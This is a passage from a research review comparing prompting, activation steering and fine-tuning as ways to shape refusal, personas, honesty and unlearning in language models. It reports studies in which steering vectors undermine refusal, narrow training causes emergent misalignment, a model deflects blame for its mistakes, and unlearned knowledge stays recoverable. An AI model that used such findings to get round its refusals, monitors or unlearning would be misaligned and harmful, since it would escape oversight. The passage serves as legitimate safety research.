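A fixed change can still look successful on a small test. A matrix and a bias together can match any three shifts on the three tokens above. In a model with 4,000 dimensions, they can generally match any shifts on 4,001 tokens, but they may not match the shift on another token.

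Dherin and colleagues therefore fitted a fixed weight change to as many as 100 queries under the same context and tested it on 100 others. As the number of fitted queries grew, the errors on the new queries approached those on the fitted ones. This suggests that a fixed change can approximate a context quite well, at least in the single-layer regression model they used. They doubt that a fixed change can represent a context exactly in general.

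### Can steering replace a prompt, or a prompt replace steering?

An engineer can add any vector to an activation, but a prompt must be made of tokens from the model's vocabulary. Imitating a prompt with a steering vector is therefore easier than the reverse.

Zhu and Zhu proved that shifting one existing token can reproduce the effect of an extra prompt token on an attention head's output. The shift changes the token's key and value. The proof requires a direction that affects the attention score without affecting the value. The match is exact only for certain states of the reading token. As that token's query moves away from those states, the error can grow in proportion to the distance, and longer prompts generally make the match harder to maintain. Measurements on OLMo 3 7B followed this pattern. The result covers attention at a single layer, and they do not claim it extends to a whole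 model.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt exactly reproduces a steered activation. A model accepts a finite number of prompts, which produce a finite number of points in a continuous space. The steered activation would have to land exactly on one of these points. Even if someone chose a vector that achieved this at one token, the activations would almost surely differ at the next.

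Mishra and colleagues conclude that successful steering should not count as evidence that a prompt could cause the same failure. This is reasonable advice, since someone who can only send text cannot add vectors, but their theorem gives it little support. The theorem rules out only exact equality, so it holds even if the difference is in the tenth decimal place. Its proof builds on an earlier result that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations, including two wordings of the same instruction. Those wordings can still affect behaviour in the same way, and a prompt and a steering vector might too.

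### How closely can steering imitate fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning turns Wx into Wx + ΔWx. The second term is a shift in activations that depends on the input x. A fixed steering vector adds the same shift for every request, so it can't be selective in the way that Jain and colleagues' weight changes were.

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *COLD-Steer*, derive a fixed vector from a single step of training. The step shifts the activation for a new input by an amount that depends on how similarly that input and each training example respond to changes in the weights. If every pair is assumed to be equally similar, the shift is the same for every input. The usual steering vector, which is the difference between the average activations of two groups of examples, is a special case, but it corresponds to training that pushes the two groups' activations apart, not to the usual training that makes approved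 responses more likely.

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out where steering could best imitate fine-tuning. In a simple MLP, the output is W₂φ(W₁h), where φ is a nonlinear function. For small changes, steering the input by δ has the same effect as changing W₁ by ΔW₁ if

W₁δ = ΔW₁h

Changing an MLP's second weight matrix, W₂, adds ΔW₂φ(W₁h) to the MLP's output. Steering the MLP's input generally can't reproduce this change. Steering its output could, but would miss the part of the residual stream that bypasses the MLP. In a Llama model, the MLP's output was only 40–70% as large as the sum of the two, so the researchers steered the sum.

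They trained a small adapter at every layer that used the current activation to calculate a shift. On six tests, mostly of reasoning, the adapters' average accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The next table shows how far two simpler versions fell short. One used trained, fixed vectors, and the other let the shift depend on the activation, but only along one direction per layer.

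| Model | Fixed vectors | One-direction adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Gemma-3-1B | 4.7 points | 1.5 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7 points | 0.9 points |

Letting the shift depend on the activation helped in three of the four models. But most of the remaining gap closed only with the full adapter, which could use eight directions per layer and had many more parameters. Whether the full adapter still counts as steering is also debatable. In its linear form, it multiplies the activation by a trained matrix, so it is a small weight change where the original model had no weights.

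Two interventions can have similar accuracy without computing the same function. In *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, an earlier account of this work, Adila and Cooper calculated the exact difference between a base model's activations and a fine-tuned model's, then replaced it with the best linear approximation. The resulting output probabilities were often further from the fine-tuned model's than those produced by ReFT, an existing steering method.

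In the paper's example, a layer outputs x + F(x), where F(x) equals x for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. For x = 1, the output is 2. Fine-tuning could raise it to 4 by tripling the weight on F, an adapter could do so by doubling the whole output, and a fixed vector could do so by adding 2. For x = −1, the original output is −1, and the same three changes produce −1, −2 and 1, respectively. Adila and colleagues prove a more general result for fine-tuning and linear adapters. If F stays fixed, fine-tuning the weights after it can't change the part of the signal that bypasses the MLP, and a linear adapter can't change that part separately from the part that passes through the MLP.

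Training can still lead both kinds of intervention to similar solutions. When the researchers trained weight changes and adapters together, the two learned largely the same directions early on, and forcing them to learn different directions often improved accuracy. All these experiments measured performance on ordinary tasks, so they don't show whether an adapter trained to refuse would respond to jailbreaks the same way as a fine-tuned model.

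### Context as evidence, steering as a prior

Two interventions could be interchangeable in their effect on behaviour even if they produce different activations. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a way to convert between them. They describe a model's answers as if it held a degree of belief in a concept c, such as a persona it should adopt, as opposed to the alternative c′. By Bayes' rule, after a context x,

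log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first term on the right is the prior, the belief before any evidence, and the second is the evidence from the context. In the theory, steering shifts the prior in proportion to its strength m, whatever the context contains. Each example of the persona adds evidence, with diminishing returns. For N examples, this gives

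log-odds = b + km + γN^q

where b is the starting point, k and γ measure the model's sensitivity to steering and examples, and q is less than 1.

The table shows the probability that an answer fits the persona when b is −4, k and γ are 1, and q is 0.5.

| Steering strength | No examples | 9 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.2% | 5% | 12% |
| 0 | 2% | 27% | 50% |
| 2 | 12% | 73% | 88% |

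Steering at strength 2 always adds 2 to the log-odds, but this raises the probability by 10 percentage points with no examples and by 46 points with nine. The theory predicts that probability follows an S-shaped curve as either N^q or steering strength increases, and that the two effects add up in the log-odds. We can use these predictions to calculate the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not, which in the table is 16 without steering, 4 at strength 2 and 36 at strength −2.

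Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. They gave the model up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fitted the persona, while steering it at many strengths. At strengths left out of the fitting, predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98 on average, and predicted and actual crossover points correlated at 0.97. The overall fit was about as good in Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B, though the crossover correlation fell to 0.91 in Qwen. For traits the model was already inclined to show, the overall correlation was 0.87.

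These tests mostly checked whether the formula could interpolate between steering strengths for a persona it had already been fitted to. Many of the probabilities are close to 0% or 100%, where almost any S-shaped curve would fit well, so the crossover points are a harder test. The theory also has limits. Very strong steering pushed answers towards 50%, and steering had no clear effect on some other models, such as phi-4-mini.

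The log-odds of "yes" over "no" are the difference between two output scores, and the residual stream adds together contributions from many components. The effects of examples and steering could therefore add up even if the two promoted "yes" through separate components, so a good fit doesn't require a single internal belief that both interventions change.

In the formula, the evidence from examples has no upper limit, so a long enough context outweighs any fixed amount of steering a defender applies. In the table, steering against the persona only raises the number of examples needed from 16 to 36. This fits what is known about many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills the context with examples of unwanted behaviour. The formula is less informative about system prompts, because the experiments used examples as context and the formula has no term for the weight of an instruction.

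### Equal on one request, different on the next

For each token, some weight change reproduces the prompt's effect, but a single weight change may not reproduce it for every token. This matters because a safeguard has to work on requests its designers have not seen. The table illustrates the problem with the toy model from the first section, whose three interventions gave the same result on the toxic-gas request. It compares that request with two others, listing the component along r for each. The model refuses when this component is above 5.

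| Request | Fine-tuning | System prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a toxic gas | 8, refuses | 8, refuses | 8, refuses |
| Another dangerous request, which the prompt doesn't mention | 8, refuses | 2, complies | 8, refuses |
| How to store a product safely | 0, complies | 0, complies | 6, refuses |

On the second request, the prompt fails because head B writes only about topics that the instruction forbids. On the third, steering causes a false refusal because it adds 6 to everything.

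A business might want to replace a long safety prompt with a vector or a weight change, perhaps to reduce computing costs. A weight change recalculated for each token would save nothing, because the model would still have to process the prompt. It would also reproduce the prompt's failures as well as its successes. A fixed vector or weight change would cost less to run but could fail on different requests than the prompt does. The business would need to test it on requests not used to fit it, including disguised requests, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and requests made late in a long conversation.

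## What differs when the same behaviour is prompted, steered or trained?

Most studies of steering compare it only with other steering methods or with prompting, as Ostermann and colleagues point out. Few direct comparisons include a weight change. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting, steering and training, but for personas rather than refusals. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B eleven personas, such as sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious, and tested how well each persona persisted when the model was instructed to drop it.

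For the trained version, the researchers wrote about ten first-person statements describing each persona. A larger model answered requests with these statements in its system prompt. Preference optimisation then trained the smaller model to favour those answers over its own, so the trained persona began as an imitation of a prompted one. The smaller model next generated 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself as further training data. Both stages trained LoRA adapters, which are small, low-rank sets of weight changes added to a frozen model.

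The researchers collected answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the prompts with one of eight added instructions, such as one that told the model to ignore any role-play and answer naturally. A classifier trained on the original answers to recognise the personas checked whether each persona was still present. Prompted personas broke most easily, and the models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steered personas held up much better in Llama and Gemma, but poorly in Qwen. Trained personas held up best on average.

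However, the added instruction doesn't test each method equally, because it directly contradicts a persona prompt, which the trained model doesn't have. When the trained model is asked to behave naturally, the persona may be its natural behaviour. The test supports Maiya and colleagues' conclusion that training changed the models' default character, but it doesn't show that a trained refusal would survive a jailbreak better than a prompted one.

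The type of training also mattered. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in its usual style, and a trained model then continued. Models that had completed both stages of training received classifier scores of 0.86 to 0.95 out of 1, while those that had completed only the first received 0.66 to 0.84. Maiya and colleagues did not run this test on prompted or steered models.

Steering also made some answers exaggerated or incoherent. A language model judged the trained answers more coherent than the steered ones in 78–94% of comparisons, depending on the model. It rated the trained answers above the prompted ones in about 90% of comparisons for Llama and Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma. The same language model had supplied the answers for the first stage of training, so its ratings may be biased towards models that imitated it. A stronger steering vector could make a persona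 both harder to remove and less coherent.

### Prompting and training a model to refuse

Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) compared how prompting and fine-tuning affect models' responses to harmful requests in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*. Vision-language models process images as well as text, and many can mark an object's location with a point or a box, known as grounding. A robot might then act on those coordinates. The researchers wrote 15,401 pairs of harmful requests that differed only in whether they asked for a written answer or a location. Five models refused the location requests less often, by an average of 31 to 59 percentage points depending on the type of harm.

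One safety prompt told the model to refuse dangerous or unethical requests, and a second also let it refuse by returning placeholder coordinates. Two open models were also fine-tuned on 120 to 300 refusals mixed with harmless examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful grounding requests that each model refused, averaged across direct harm, social bias and physical safety.

| Model | No safety prompt | General safety prompt | Prompt offering a placeholder | Fine-tuned to refuse in words | Fine-tuned to return a placeholder |
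|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.9 | 20.4 | 20.8 | 86.1 | 93.5 |
| VisionReasoner-7B | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 92.9 | 83.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.6 | 22.9 | 27.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.5 | 73.8 | 76.4 | not tested | not tested |

In the two open models, prompting left refusal below 21%, while fine-tuning raised it by 76 to 90 points. Fine-tuning also caused fewer false refusals than prompting in Qwen. The fine-tuned versions refused about 7% of harmless requests, while the placeholder prompt raised that rate from 3.6% to 19.4%. But the same prompts were much more effective in Claude, so prompting doesn't always fail as it did in the smaller models.

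Fine-tuning could fail too. When Shayegani and colleagues removed the grounding refusals from Qwen's training data and kept 20 written ones, the model refused at most 3% of harmful grounding requests in each category, fewer than before training. Those 20 examples did increase written refusals in two of the three categories. Training on 100 grounding refusals and no written ones increased both kinds. A weight change that increases refusals in one form of output therefore doesn't necessarily increase them in another, and what the training examples cover may matter as much as the choice between prompting and training.

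Training the models to refuse in words also shifted their activations along the refusal direction, on a scale where typical harmless text requests score 0 and harmful ones score 1. Scores for harmful grounding requests rose from 0.08 to 0.49 in VisionReasoner and from 0.23 to 0.56 in Qwen, while scores for harmless ones changed by at most 0.10. These measurements cover only the original and fine-tuned models without a safety prompt, so a prompt might move activations in the same direction but not far enough, or it might act differently.

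Without a safety prompt, VisionReasoner's written reasoning supported refusal on 64.5% of the social-bias requests, but the model still marked a location on more than 99% of them. The general safety prompt raised support for refusal only to 68.1% and left the model's answers almost unchanged. These results suggest that the main problem for these requests was that the reasoning didn't control the coordinates. Fine-tuning on grounding refusals largely fixed this problem.

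### A persona can be safe as a prompt and unsafe as a vector

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, built 25 personas from five standard personality traits and measured how often each one led a model to answer harmful requests. The prompted version described the persona in about 50 words. For the steered version, they built a vector for each trait from 200 pairs of contrasting examples and added together the vectors for the persona's traits.

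In Llama-3.1-8B, a highly conscientious and agreeable persona gave unsafe answers to 3.8% of requests when prompted and 81.8% when steered, the highest rate of any steered persona. The conscientiousness vector pointed away from the refusal direction, so adding it weakened refusal even though the trait sounds safe. This matches the earlier jailbreak experiments with steering vectors.

Li, Yang and colleagues tested whether the gap arose only because the steering was stronger than the prompt. They matched how strongly the two versions expressed the persona on harmless requests, and the gap remained. They also cut the steering to a quarter of its strength. It then produced fewer unsafe answers overall than prompting, but the personas that were most dangerous when prompted still tended to be the safest when steered. The rank correlation was −0.90 (p = 0.037), which corresponds to only five personas,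 so this second check is weaker.

The overall pattern was reversed in Gemma-3-27B and two Qwen3.5 models, where prompted personas led to unsafe answers on 25–32% of requests and steered ones on 4–11%. The lower rates under steering may reflect a weaker intervention rather than resistance to steering. The experiments used vectors of the same length in every model but matched the strength of the two methods only in Llama, and a vector of a given length is a weaker intervention in a model with larger activations.

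The researchers also compared activations in Llama. A persona prompt produced activations similar to those from the same prompt with example conversations added, with a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.92. This is unsurprising, because both prompts contained the same description. The similarity between steering and prompting was only 0.11 to 0.20, and Li, Yang and colleagues conclude that the two follow different pathways. The low similarity shows that the activations differ in the layers examined, but different shifts can still feed into the same components later, as Cheng and colleagues found with their three refusal vectors.

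Prompts can also draw on knowledge that a steering vector may not capture. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored 90.8 for expressing personality traits, compared with 87.9 for a prompted Llama 3.1 8B. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. Naming a person in the prompt lets the model use what it has learned about them, while a single vector may capture little more than that person's general manner.

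### Persona vectors across interfaces

Researchers can use a persona vector to compare prompting, steering and training on one scale. The vector is the difference between a model's average activations over responses with a trait and over responses without it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes producing the two sets of responses by prompting a model with opposite persona instructions, so the vector measures the effect of a prompt. Researchers can then steer the model by adding the vector to its activations, and can measure how far fine-tuning moves the model along the same vector.

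Chen and colleagues developed this method in 2025 and, according to Maiya and colleagues, showed that persona vectors can monitor and steer traits, including during fine-tuning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the component of the last prompt token's activation along a persona vector predicts how strongly the reply will express the trait. Subtracting the vector could suppress an unwanted trait that fine-tuning has introduced. Prompted and trained versions of a trait must therefore have something in common, though not necessarily every component.

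Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested how closely the two versions match. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. After they trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-32B on code with security flaws, the model gave misaligned answers to 3.4% of questions unrelated to code. They extracted one direction by comparing misaligned answers with aligned ones, and another by applying Chen and colleagues' prompting method to the model before this training.

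Adding either the direction derived from misaligned answers or the one derived from prompts caused broad misalignment, although the two overlapped only modestly. The adapter's weight changes wrote along the misaligned-answer direction 3.7 times as strongly as expected by chance. For the prompt-derived direction, the figure was only 1.0 to 1.5 times chance in every condition, although Drake and Eberstadt had expected a similar result. A prompt-derived vector can therefore cause the same behaviour as training without being the direction that training mainly uses.

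Changing all the weights through full fine-tuning on the same code led to misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time. It also moved the model's activations away from the direction found in misaligned answers, with a cosine similarity of −0.10, compared with 0.11 for the adapter. On a second set of texts, both methods moved activations away from this direction, but full fine-tuning moved them further. The rate of misaligned answers also depends on the training data, and was about 22% after full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice.

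Suppressing a direction during training can also have a different effect from removing it from a finished model. Removing the misalignment direction from one finished model cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. But when Drake and Eberstadt steered models away from it during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter one. Training may have produced the behaviour by another route. This fits the view in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) that such vectors summarise a model's representations but don't fully explain the mechanism.

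Cosine similarity between whole activations can overstate how much the effects of prompting and training overlap. *Personality Vector* (2025) reports a similarity above 0.90 between the activations of a prompted model and those of one fine-tuned for the same personality, but most of each activation may have nothing to do with personality. If a prompt moves an activation from (10, 0) to (10, 1) and training moves it to (10, −1), the results have a similarity of 0.98 even though the shifts are opposite.

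Comparing the shifts themselves avoids this problem. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained two adapters on the same tasks, one that adds the same shift to every input and one that uses LoRA. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, the constant shift and the LoRA adapter's average shift had a cosine similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.06 when the LoRA weights were random. Steering and weight changes can therefore produce similar shifts when they are trained on the same examples, though these were not safety tasks.

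An unsigned project page, *Activation-space analyses*, compares 134 LoRA adapters for Qwen3.5-4B with system prompts describing the same traits. The activation shifts caused by the adapters and prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 when the traits matched and 0.34 when they differed, so part of the similarity was not specific to the trait.

### Repairing prompted and trained dishonesty with one vector

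If prompted and trained misbehaviour share a later mechanism, one steering vector might correct both. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, 2026) built an honesty vector from 50 scenarios in which Llama-3.3-70B had to report its own mistake. The model answered each scenario twice, under system prompts that differed only in whether they told it to be truthful or to deflect. The researchers trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations and used its direction as the vector.

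Instead of adding this vector to every token, their most effective method on the honesty tests steered only tokens on the dishonest side of the classifier's boundary. If v is the direction scaled to length 1, ρ a token's component along it, m the boundary and s the target, the software applies

h′ = h + (s − ρ)v if ρ < m

and otherwise leaves h unchanged. For example, with a boundary of 2 and a target of 5, a token at 1 moves to 5, while a token at 3 stays where it is.

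The steering method made the model more honest when a system prompt told it to deceive. It also worked on a copy of the model that Herbster and colleagues had made misaligned by training it on risky financial advice. That training lowered the model's score on the honesty benchmark MASK from 56.3% to 46.2%, and steering raised it to 79.4%. The steering vector came from the original model and still worked after fine-tuning changed the weights. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), honesty steering also remained competitive in two models after LoRA fine-tuning.

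But the repaired model was much more honest than the original was before the harmful training, and it scored about the same as the original with steering (81.2%). The vector therefore seems to push both models towards a high level of honesty rather than reverse the particular change that training made. Something similar may happen here to what happens in the toy model, where adding 6 along r causes a refusal whichever head has failed.

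Herbster and colleagues infer that the harmful training didn't rotate the honesty direction. Their result shows that the old direction still worked, but it could have worked even after a considerable rotation. If the old and new directions had a cosine similarity of 0.6, moving 10 units along the old one would still move the activation 6 units along the new one. Steering towards honesty also reduced Llama's general ability, because the activations for many ordinary requests fell near or below the boundary.

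Weight edits can also counter a persona that certain prompts bring out. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) describes an edit that moved activations for prompts targeting a persona closer to those for matched prompts. For impolite, apathetic and evil personas, mainly the targeted activations moved, but for sycophancy and hallucination, both sets did. This evidence comes from a two-dimensional map that can distort distances, so it supports the claim that the edit affects prompted states more clearly than the claim that prompting and weight editing share a mechanism.

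### Does a persona change what the model represents as true?

A model can play Darwin and claim that light travels through an invisible ether while still representing the claim as false. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this with 15 historical personas in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, then applied the probes to false claims that each persona would have believed. They scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. In separate tests, they had a model make such a claim, then challenged the model and checked whether it defended the claim or used it in later reasoning.

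The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training. The last row uses different false claims, including denials of historical atrocities, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Training | Average shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
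| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Prompting gave the model the right identity in every test but, like ordinary fine-tuning, barely changed the truth scores. Under both methods, claims the persona would have believed scored higher than similar false claims it would have rejected, but they were still closer to false than to true. Both methods therefore seem mostly to change what the model says, while character training begins to change what it treats as true. Sturgeon and colleagues kept the persona's system prompt when testing the persona-trained models, so the first two rows combine training with prompting.

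Character training rotated the truth direction most, although emergent misalignment made false claims look truer, so the size of the rotation doesn't show how far false claims moved along the direction. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.40 after character training, 0.58 after emergent misalignment and 0.82 after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers retrained the probes for each fine-tuned model to allow for such rotations, but used the original probe for prompted personas because prompting doesn't change the weights.

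However, prompts can change how a model represents information even when its weights are fixed. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) prompted models to adopt political personas and found that probes trained without a persona gave politically slanted ratings of truth and morality. Their statements were controversial, unlike most of the scientific errors that Sturgeon and colleagues used, and a persona may shift contested judgements more easily than settled facts. The probes may also have misread the activations if the personas changed how a judgement was encoded but not the judgement itself.

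*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* gives direct evidence that a model's encoding of traits changes with the persona it is prompted to play. Vectors for traits such as assertiveness differed when extracted under different personas, and so did the success of steering and probes. If truth directions change in the same way, the original probe might understate prompting's effect on the truth scores. Retraining the probe under each prompt would test this. It would also show whether a safety monitor built for the default assistant needs adjusting when an operator changes the persona in the system prompt.

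## Does unlearning erase knowledge or block access to it?

Under the strict definition given earlier, unlearning succeeds if the model matches one retrained without the forget set. Researchers usually test this with invented facts, which make retraining practical. A common test, TOFU, contains 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors. Researchers train one model on all the pairs and another on all but the forget set. They then apply unlearning to the first model and compare it with the second.

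To closely match a model that never trained on the data, an unlearned model should also make the same kind of mistake. Kim and colleagues asked models for the name of a geology author born in Karachi on a given date. The right answer was Hina Ameen, but a model retrained without data about her guessed Anaya Jehangir. Four of six unlearned models still gave the real name, two of them slightly garbled. A fifth replied that the name was not provided, which kept it from the user but differed from the retrained model's behavior of guessing. Only the sixth, unlearned with Kim and colleagues' own method, TULIP, made the same wrong guess as the retrained model.

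### What the training objectives do

The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers ℓ(y), the negative log-probability of the right answer y, and gradient ascent raises it. Since ℓ has no upper limit, training keeps pushing even after the answer has become extremely unlikely, and the model can collapse into nonsense. Gradient difference, or GradDiff, limits the damage by adding a retain set of material that the model should still know. It minimises

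−ℓ(forget) + α ℓ(retain)

where α sets the balance between the two.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) replaces the first term with one that levels off. Let r be the forgotten answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. Apart from the retain term, NPO minimises

(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

which approaches zero as r falls. Compared with gradient ascent, it pushes the answer's probability down with a relative strength of 2r^β/(1 + r^β). With β at 0.1, this strength falls from 1 to 0.67 once the answer is a thousand times less likely, and to 0.18 once it is ten billion times less likely. SimNPO, a variant, drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the answer.

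Other methods teach a replacement answer. IdkNLL fine-tunes the model to say "I don't know", IdkDPO trains it to prefer that reply to the true answer, and AltPO trains it to prefer a plausible false answer. UNDIAL has the model imitate its own earlier predictions with the true answer's scores lowered. IdkNLL resembles ordinary refusal training, and Son and colleagues found that "I don't know" refusals and safety refusals share much of their direction in activation space. IdkNLL may therefore add a refusal without removing the fact.

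Representation misdirection (RMU) changes activations directly. At a chosen layer, it minimises

‖h − cu‖² on the forget set + α ‖h − h₀‖² on the retain set

where h is the current activation, h₀ the original model's activation, u a random direction and c a fixed length. Training changes only that layer and the two before it, so the later layers stay the same but receive an activation with little connection to the answer. RMU resembles steering that someone has trained into the weights, except that it acts selectively on the forget set. LUNAR, a related method, moves the activations towards a region that produces refusals, so it deliberately uses the model's refusal mechanism to unlearn.

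### Unlearning without changing the weights

In *CAP*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to get the same behaviour from a prompt. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters generates a prefix for each question, and a large model with frozen weights receives both. Reinforcement learning rewards the small model when the large one fails to answer questions from the forget set correctly but still answers other questions correctly.

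They tested this on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, where guessing scores about 25%. In Zephyr-7B, the prefixes cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 24.8%, while NPO cut it to 43.1%. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 54.1% to 51.5% with the prefixes and to 48.6% with NPO. The method also worked on GPT-4.1, a closed model whose weights the researchers could not edit. Its biology accuracy fell from 88.8% to 35.9% with the prefixes, but only to 85.0% with a plain instruction to forget.

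The prefix doesn't change the weights, and removing it restores the original behaviour. Accuracy at the level of guessing is therefore not evidence of erasure, and accuracy below that level can even suggest that the knowledge remains. In-context unlearning, another prompt-based method, reduced Zephyr's score on the cybersecurity questions to 15.9%. A model that knew nothing but always chose an option would score higher, so Zephyr was either avoiding correct answers it could recognise or often failing to give a valid choice.

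### What probes find after unlearning

Changes to the weights can hide knowledge just as completely. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues prove this for a model's output layer in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026). The output layer turns the final activation into a score for every token, then converts the scores into probabilities. If moving the activation along some direction raises every score equally, the probabilities don't change. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 7, 6 and 5. A fact stored along that direction would be in the activation but would not affect the answer.

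The theorem shows that suppression without erasure is possible, but not that real methods work this way. It also concerns statistical information, which isn't the same as knowledge. If an activation identifies a question, someone with the answer key can use it to look up the answer, even if the model never learned that answer.

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested real unlearning methods by training a new output layer at each depth of an unlearned model. They trained each one on part of the forget set to write answers from the activations at that depth, then tested it on the rest. They found substantial leakage of the forgotten material across TOFU, WMDP and a benchmark of news and books. For example, after NPO, Llama-2-7B gave 2004 as the year of a party described in a news article, but the new output layer at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. RMU had looked robust in earlier work with linear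 probes, but it leaked badly when the probe could generate text.

A trained probe's correct answers can also come from its own training rather than from the model. TOFU has about 20 questions per author, so a probe trained on some of them may learn enough about an author to guess the others. Running the same probe on a retrained model would show how large this effect is.

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, used linear probes to compare several unlearning methods on Qwen3-8B and the WMDP biology questions. Their method, LOCUS, first patches activations between hazardous questions and matched harmless ones to find the modules that matter. It then edits the weights to remove from those modules' inputs the directions that distinguish hazardous questions from harmless ones, sparing directions needed for general abilities, and finishes with a small amount of further training.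 The edit is much like the one that deletes the refusal direction.

| Model | Accuracy of the model's answers | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8% | above 76% in late layers |
| Gradient ascent | 38.9% | about 67–68% |
| Representation-based unlearning | 42.3% | about 67–68% |
| LOCUS | 37.8% | about 31.5% in the edited layers |

Gradient ascent removed about two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing but less than a fifth of the probe's. That looks like suppression, though the probe was an unreliable guide to what the model could use. The probe was already at least 11 points more accurate than the original model, so it either read information that the model didn't use or learned something from its own training. With LOCUS, the model did better than the probe, so the model still had access to information that a linear probe in those layers missed.

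### Forming an answer and reading it out

A causal test has to show that a model's own layers can use the knowledge that remains after unlearning. Kim and colleagues' transplant experiments show where in the model to look. The researchers divide the computation into two stages, in which earlier layers form the answer by linking the question to the fact and later layers read it out as a token. After transplants into an oracle that had never trained on the forget set, the oracle could read out answers it had never learned, so readout is a general ability. Ideal unlearning would therefore disrupt answer formation and leave readout intact.

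A method that damages readout can also prevent the right answer, but it leaves that answer in the activations and breaks layers that other answers need. Two studies of multilingual models suggest this happens in practice. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), activations barely changed in the first two-thirds of the layers after unlearning and diverged sharply only near the output, though high cosine similarity in the earlier layers could hide a small but important change. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026), unlearning at layers 9 and 16 erased the knowledge and preserved other abilities, but unlearning at layer 30 failed to erase it.

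The boundary between the two stages is the earliest layer from which the transplant keeps working. It varies between inputs, so a layer that reads out one answer may still be forming another. Because developers rarely have an oracle, TULIP estimates the boundary for each input with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers. TULIP finds the earliest layer from which the right token stays the top prediction, then trains the model to make the activation there perpendicular to that token's output vector.

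Choosing the layer for each input also improved older methods, which supports the idea that they had been damaging readout. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the general ability score from 0.80 to 0.94 for GradDiff and from 0.86 to 0.95 for NPO, compared with 0.94 for the retrained model. RMU had done little harm before the change, but its answers became harder to distinguish statistically from the retrained model's. Each comparison used only one training run.

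The transplants came from a model that had not undergone unlearning, so they show where an intact model holds an answer, but not whether the answer remains after unlearning.

### A score for the depth of erasure

Lee and colleagues tested the unlearned models themselves by transplanting activations from them into the original model, one layer at a time, at the tokens where the model is about to produce the answer. Their Unlearning Depth Score summarises how these transplants compare with a baseline that uses activations from a retrained model, as described in the first section.

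For layer l, let R_l be the average drop in the log-probability of the answer's tokens when the activations come from the retrained model, and let U_l be the drop when they come from the unlearned model. The score uses only layers where R_l is above 0.05. At each of these, the erased share is

E_l = U_l / R_l

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The final score averages the shares, giving more weight to layers where the retrained model causes a larger drop:

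score = Σ R_l E_l / Σ R_l

A score of 0 means that the fact is intact, and 1 means that it is as absent as in the retrained model.

One of the questions concerned an author who writes historical fiction. Lee and colleagues had used IdkDPO to unlearn this fact, and they report these values for five of the layers:

| Layer | Drop with retrained activations | Drop with unlearned activations | Erased share |
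|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

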